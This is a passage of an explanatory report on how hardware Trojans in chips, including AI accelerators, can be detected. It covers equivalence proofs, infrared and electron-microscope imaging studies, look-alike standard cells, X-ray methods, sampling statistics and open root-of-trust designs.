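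Suppose a circuit should double each number it receives, but a Trojan makes it return a wrong answer after it has received 3, 1 and 4 in a row. To find it, a tester would have to send that sequence by chance. In the proof, one copy of the circuit can start as if it had just received 3, 1 and 4, while the other starts normally. When both then receive 5, the normal copy returns 10 and the other returns 11, which exposes the Trojan. A sequence of a million numbers would be no harder to catch, because the software starts from the state that the sequence leads to, without running through it.

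The method detected every Trojan of this kind in the accelerators on Trust-Hub, a public collection of test designs, but it requires the manufacturer to hand over the design's source code. It also doesn't suit a whole GPU, because a GPU stores results in memory and uses them later, so its answers depend on earlier inputs. The method might suit some of the arithmetic circuits inside a GPU.

It would also miss the altered multiplier. That Trojan's trigger depends only on the two numbers currently being multiplied, so both copies would unlock the memory at the same moment and the software would find no difference. Duque Antón and colleagues leave such triggers to other methods, which they consider effective. Most importantly, the proof covers only the design, so it can't show that the factory built the chip to match.

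### One company behind both the design and the reference values

The company that sells a chip normally writes both the chip's specification and its reference values. If the company hid a function in the chip, the chip would still match both.

Part of the answer is that most companies that design chips don't own an advanced factory, as *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains. They send their design files to a separate manufacturer, called a foundry. Comparing a finished chip with the design files therefore checks one company's work against another's, which can expose a dishonest employee at the foundry or someone who altered the files on the way there.

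A match with the design files doesn't rule out a Trojan inserted by a dishonest designer, since the Trojan would be in those files too. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design is honest when it leaves the designer. A regulator that doubts this would need its own experts to read the design, which a company with valuable trade secrets will be reluctant to allow.

### Why nobody can hash a circuit

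Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an engineer who has worked on chips and helped build an open-source laptop, explains a deeper problem in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay on his blog, bunnie studios. He begins with why people can trust open-source software that they haven't read. Experts review the code, and anyone can then hash their own copy to confirm that it is identical to the reviewed one. The computer can do this immediately before it runs the program, so an attacker has very little time to change the program after the check.

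Experts can review a hardware design, but there is no "hardware hash function" that shows whether the chip in front of a customer matches it. The closest substitute is to take the chip apart under a microscope, which destroys it. An inspection at the factory leaves the chip intact, but couriers, customs officers and warehouse workers handle it afterwards. Huang (2020), in *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem*, compares relying on such an inspection to checking a file's hash on a server, then downloading the file and running it without checking again.

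The missing hash also affects software, because a chip computes the software hashes. An altered chip could report the correct hash for altered code.

An attestation key identifies a particular chip, but the key doesn't depend on the chip's circuits, so it can't be used to detect changes to them. If someone altered the circuits at the foundry, the manufacturer could later install a key and certify it without noticing the change.

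Huang proposes verifying much simpler machines. His essay describes Betrusted, a device for private messages. Its keyboard is made only of switches and wires, and its screen has circuits large enough to inspect with a cheap microscope. Its processor is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user arranges after buying it. Each user can arrange them differently, so a foundry that altered a few circuits wouldn't know what they would later do. Huang presents this as a compromise, because the FPGA's own silicon is still closed.

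This is a good answer for a small device that guards a key or controls a network connection, but not for a modern GPU, which is the kind of hardware Huang considers impractical to verify.

### Infrared images of a chip on its board

Huang later found a cheap way to look at a chip without removing it from its circuit board. Silicon becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths slightly longer than the eye can see, and an ordinary digital camera can detect that light without its infrared filter. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) shone infrared light through the back of several chips and photographed the lowest layers of metal. An earlier team had used a tool that cost about a million dollars to get similar images.

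The pictures clearly show large structures, such as blocks of memory, but not individual logic gates, the small circuits that carry out single logical operations. One pixel covered about 1.7 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in one image, while a gate made with 28-nanometre technology is about 0.8 micrometres tall. The industry names generations of chips in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer generations with smaller circuits.

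Huang therefore wants to combine the infrared pictures with a self-test built into the chip. A Trojan would need extra circuits to fake the right answers, and if the test depends on enough stored data, those circuits should be large enough to show up in the pictures. He roughly estimates that a few bits would be enough for a 28-nanometre chip and that newer chips would need more, but he hasn't tested this against a real Trojan.

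The method requires a chip with an exposed back. Many phone and computer chips have one, but an inspector would first have to take the cooling equipment off a data-centre GPU. The method also works best when the inspector knows what the picture should look like, and only the manufacturer knows that for a closed design.

### The "Red Team vs. Blue Team" study

An electron microscope can show individual gates, but it images only the surface, so an inspector has to grind or etch away the layers that cover them. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues, is the best-known test of this method for finding hardware Trojans.

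The researchers used four chips that Moos had designed, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre generations. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos changed the design files. His colleagues, without knowing what he had changed or where, took several thousand pictures of each chip and had a program compare them with the files. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they found 37 of the 40 changes. The program also flagged about 500 unaltered places among more than 1.5 million.

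Each of those places was a standard cell, a small ready-made circuit from a library that the foundry provides. Twenty-four of the 40 changes replaced one standard cell with another, and all three misses were among them. Dorschel and colleagues later ran an improved program on the same pictures and compared the results for these 24 replacements:

| Chip generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
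|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new program missed nothing, but false alarms rose on two of the four chips. (The paper's text reports fewer false alarms on three chips, which contradicts its table.) On the 65-nanometre chip, the program often misidentified bright spots in the pictures as parts of a cell.

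These results are encouraging for an initial screening. In 2023, only about 1 in 25 of the flagged cells was a real replacement, but a person can examine 500 pictures. At the 2023 rate of about one false alarm per 3,000 cells, an AI chip with three billion cells would produce a million false alarms, too many for a person to check. Both generations of the program also performed far better on some chips than on others, and neither study tested the much newer technology that manufacturers use for AI chips.

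Moos's changes were also fairly easy to detect. Dorschel and colleagues point out that the cells in one of his replacements look rather different on close inspection. A careful attacker would choose cells that look the same.

### Altered cells that look identical

In the 2026 study, Dorschel and colleagues therefore measured how many such cells there are. In the microscope pictures, each cell appears as a pattern of bright dots, which are vertical connections between layers. The researchers averaged up to 50 pictures of every type of cell to remove noise. They then compared pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair from 0 for no matching dots to 1 for an identical pattern.

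Most pairs were easy to tell apart, but the 28-nanometre library had five pairs with a perfect score. The 90 and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, though its closest pair scored 0.97. In most of the closest pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. For example, given a 1, a buffer outputs a 1 and an inverter outputs a 0. The researchers call these pairs "invisible inversions".

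A better microscope wouldn't necessarily help, because the patterns themselves are the same. The average similarity was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the newest. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to grow as chips shrink, which is plausible but rests on a single 28-nanometre library.

To test whether such a swap could do real damage, they altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Replacing two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, gave every program the highest privileges, so any program could read secret keys or bypass secure boot. They didn't manufacture either chip.

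The 65-nanometre version is the less convincing of the two, because that library has no identical pairs. For the ten closest pairs, the new program missed at most about half of the swaps. If the three misses were independent, the program would miss all three swaps about one time in eight. But an inspector would still have to find any swaps it flagged among more than 5,000 false alarms.

Functional tests are a more serious obstacle for this Trojan. It is always active, so a tester who used an unprivileged program to read protected memory would notice that something was wrong. A Trojan with a rare trigger would survive that test, but Dorschel and colleagues say it would need many more replaced cells and much more skill. They haven't shown that anyone can build one entirely out of look-alike cells. Their result shows that imaging alone can't rule out a Trojan, but not that a Trojan can escape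 both imaging and testing.

The designer can remedy this by avoiding the nine types of cell that make up the five identical pairs. A foundry could still insert one of those cells, but it would look different from every cell in the design, so the change would be visible. Avoiding them in the 28-nanometre processor increased its area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by only 0.022 percent. The designer has to do this before manufacture, so it can't help with chips already in use.

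Other changes don't alter the circuit's shape. Manufacturers dope silicon, adding small amounts of other elements to control how it conducts, and an attacker could alter a transistor by changing only its doping. Huang says that infrared, X-ray and electron microscope images would all miss such a change. Dorschel and colleagues are a little more hopeful because some electron microscope techniques can reveal differences in doping, but they expect using them across a whole chip to be difficult and expensive.

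### X-ray images

X-rays can pass through a whole chip, so an inspector doesn't have to remove its layers. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports three-dimensional images of a commercial chip that show details as small as 4 nanometres. The researchers moved the sample through the beam in tiny steps, recorded how it scattered the X-rays at each point, and used a computer to combine the recordings into one image.

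Making this record required cutting a piece less than 5 micrometres wide out of the chip, which destroyed the chip. An H100 AI chip has 80 billion transistors. At about 100 million per square millimetre, they cover about 800 square millimetres, so an inspector would need around 40 million such pieces to cover the whole chip.

A related technique, laminography, can image flat objects without cutting a piece out of them. The Paul Scherrer Institute used it on a 16-nanometre chip and resolved details as small as 18.9 nanometres. Aeppli, Zusman and colleagues (2020) found that such images can correctly show which wires in a chip's metal layers are connected. This could expose added or rerouted wires while leaving the chip in working order.

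Both techniques need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. There are few of them, so the inspection again happens far from where the chip will be used, and the chip passes through many hands on the way there and back. Smaller instruments are improving. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) imaged part of a 130-nanometre chip without cutting it out, although they had to put a layer of platinum on the chip to produce the X-rays. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) mentions that an earlier detector needed about 240 hours to image a single region. The new detector is meant to be faster, but according to the paper, a synchrotron will always produce sharper images in less time.

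X-ray inspection also relies on the inspector having a trustworthy design to compare with the image, and on the Trojan changing the visible structure. The look-alike cells may be a problem here too, since Dorschel and colleagues expect little or no difference between some of them in the lowest metal layer.

### Working out how many chips to examine

If an inspection destroys the chip, the buyer can examine only a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends cut-and-choose, in which the supplier delivers all the chips, the buyer picks some at random to destroy, and the rest go into use. Because the supplier doesn't know which chips the buyer will pick, it can't prepare a few clean ones for inspection.

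If a fraction p of a large delivery is altered and the buyer examines n chips, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of chips altered | Chips examined | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 63 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 95 percent |

A 95 percent chance requires about 3/p chips. At $30,000 for an H100, destroying 300 chips (p = 1 percent) would cost $9 million, which the operator of a large cluster could afford. Destroying 30,000 (p = 0.01 percent) would cost $900 million.

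The table assumes that an inspection always recognises an altered chip. If inspections miss half of the altered chips, the chance of detection falls from 63 to 39 percent when 100 chips are inspected, and from 95 to 78 percent when 300 are. If they always miss a certain kind of Trojan, such as one made of identical-looking cells, a larger sample doesn't help.

The number of altered chips depends on how the attacker works. Foundries print circuits with masks, which are a kind of stencil. If someone alters the design files or a mask, every chip made with it contains the Trojan, so the buyer needs to examine only one chip, though very thoroughly. Dorschel and colleagues consider this kind of attack. If someone instead swaps a few chips during delivery, sampling will probably miss them, just as it would probably miss a single altered server. A buyer who fears a targeted swap should spend the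 money on guarding and tracking the chips it intends to use.

Besides the random sample, the buyer could examine any chips that look suspicious in the power screening that Thummala and colleagues propose.

### OpenTitan, Caliptra and other open designs

Some root-of-trust designs are now open source. OpenTitan is a design for a separate security chip, and Caliptra is one that manufacturers can build into larger chips, such as CPUs and GPUs. Anyone can read these designs, simulate them and try to prove properties of them, so customers no longer have to take the designer's word for what they contain.

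Outsiders can also look for flaws in NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. It is separate from Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used AI tools to examine the part of NVDLA that receives requests to change settings. They sent it 31 requests in a simulation. It passed 30 of them on to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission, and the remaining one had an unused address.

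Hasan and colleagues don't claim that products with NVDLA are insecure, because another part of the chip may filter the requests first. But a company that builds the accelerator into its own chip now knows it has to add such a filter. A chip without one could match the published design exactly and still let an untrusted program change the accelerator's settings. Outsiders would have had much more trouble finding this problem in a closed design.

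However, none of this proves that a factory built the published design. Huang concludes that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", and says from his own experience that people can still change a chip's masks after the design is finished. The altered Ibex processor illustrates this. Anyone can read the source code of Ibex, which OpenTitan uses, but that code would be the same whether or not a foundry had swapped the two cells.

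Huang's conclusion still seems a little too strong. A public design rules out some Trojans that a designer might otherwise hide, provided that competent people read it. It can also give inspectors a golden reference that doesn't come only from the supplier, and Huang says that infrared inspection works best with open designs for this reason. The benefit is limited because the published source code usually describes a chip's logic, not the physical layout that an inspector needs to compare cells under a microscope. That layout relies on the foundry's cell library, which foundries generally keep confidential.

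A root of trust has much less to inspect than a GPU. Its designer could publish the layout, avoid look-alike cells and include the kind of self-test that Huang proposes, with little effect on the rest of the chip. But bunnie studios warns against trusting a whole system because one component has been verified, and calls OpenTitan valuable but not sufficient by itself. If a manufacturer builds Caliptra into an otherwise closed GPU, outsiders can read the design of the part that signs the reports, but not of the circuits that run the model.
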